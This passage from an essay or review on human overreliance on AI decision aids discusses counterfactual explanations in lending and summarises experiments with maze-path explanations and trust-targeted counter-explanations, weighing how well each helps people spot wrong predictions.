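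The best evidence that strange counterfactuals reduce overreliance is still Ibrahim and colleagues' reoffending experiment, whose result may be due to chance. Good models can have strange counterfactuals too, so people need to see how often a model known to be good produces them before treating them as a warning.

Interval counterfactuals cannot replace strange ones, because all the values in an interval may be realistic. For example, F would approve every applicant with one phone number and an income of 40 or more. In an experiment by Röber and colleagues, interval counterfactuals made people more willing to leave decisions to the model.

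Strange counterfactuals are better shown to auditors and loan officers, who can have the model corrected, than to applicants, who might exploit the flaws they reveal. The bank could give applicants usable advice and show its own staff the unfiltered results, but applicants who want to contest a decision would still lack the evidence they need.

### Making mistakes easy to spot

People can also protect themselves against a bad model by checking its predictions, if checking is easy enough. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the task alone.

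They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. In most of them, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its path through the maze, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

The first experiment had 340 participants. Highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) mazes, but clearly reduced it in the largest (50 by 50). The reported effect in the largest mazes is 1.74 (95 per cent credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). If these figures are in log-odds, as seems likely from their size, highlighting the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit to about a sixth.

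In the second experiment, participants who got the path in words, such as "left, up, right", accepted more wrong exits than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who got no explanation. Following a long list of directions takes almost as much effort as solving the maze.

A third, exploratory experiment made the mistakes obvious by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong exit. With so few people, each of whom saw only about three wrong answers, the true rate of accepting wrong exits could well be several per cent or more.

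In the fourth experiment, 114 people relied less on wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the fifth, 76 people valued explanations more when the task was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

These findings help explain why the experiments on explained predictions had conflicting results. Sadeghi and colleagues suggested that explanations have more influence on people who can't easily check an answer. A large maze is hard to solve, but it's easy to see that a path through a wall is wrong, so in this case the explanation itself let people check the answer.

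Loan decisions are harder to check than a path, which is visibly wrong if it crosses a wall. Someone who reads "income 40" can't tell whether the applicant would have repaid. Even a counterfactual that mentions phone numbers reveals a flaw in the model without showing whether this particular refusal was a mistake. It would still be the clearest sign of error available to the reader, but a plausibility filter removes it.

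Experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues provide good evidence that explanations can stop people from accepting wrong predictions. The explanations were highlighted paths and written directions, so whether counterfactuals can do the same is untested. A method designed to make mistakes visible would have to look for counterfactuals that people find wrong, but the usual requirements favour those that people find sensible.

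### Reasons to doubt the prediction

If people can't check a prediction, the system can at least give them reasons to question it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested counter-explanations, which give one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. For example, one might support a diagnosis of bronchitis but add that the symptoms could have another cause.

The participants were laypeople who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each had 30 cases. They first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could change their answer. Afterwards, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right about 71 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent in a version that overstated its confidence.

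Without any intervention, doctors who had disagreed with a wrong diagnosis switched to it 26 per cent of the time when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed one group counter-explanations only when a participant's last trust rating was above 8. A second group always saw them, and a third never did. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

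At moments of high trust, the targeted counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 per cent, depending on the task and AI version. The accuracy of people's final decisions rose by 8 to 20 per cent, so people did not simply reject more of the AI's answers indiscriminately. Always showing counter-explanations helped less. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them, perhaps because they had stopped reading the explanations carefully.

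Counter-explanations may change how much people trust the AI later, so the groups compared at moments of high trust may have reached that trust in different circumstances, which weakens the comparison. The effect may also come partly from slowing people down. In another experiment, a forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust reduced overreliance without any counter-explanation.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the approach with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two groups of 30 laypeople. The system gave supporting reasons when trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. When trust was high, people who got these explanations switched to wrong answers 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.4 per cent for people who got neither kind.

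This safeguard would be difficult to use in lending. It requires a measure of each person's trust in the system, which participants in the experiments reported after every case. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interaction instead, none of their methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. Their participants also learned the right answer immediately, while a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. High trust may also be justified if the model is much better than the person using it.

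Counter-explanations address the trust people place in a single prediction, and the evidence for them comes from tests with people. They do not reveal how the model works. The simulated AI's answers were partly random, so GPT-4o wrote the reasons without access to any actual decision process. A similar tool for F could warn a loan officer that a borrower with an income of 20 may default, but not mention the phone numbers.

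Other safeguards do little to stop people from inferring a model's quality from its explanations. Improvement-focused recourse and Tešić and Hahn's note about correlations can lead to better advice, but neither shows how well the model predicts. Telling people the model's error rate would, although duties to explain decisions do not generally entitle applicants to this information. Even knowing the error rate might not be enough, since Srinivasan and Thomason's participants saw after every case whether the AI had been right and still accepted more of its mistakes when their trust was high.
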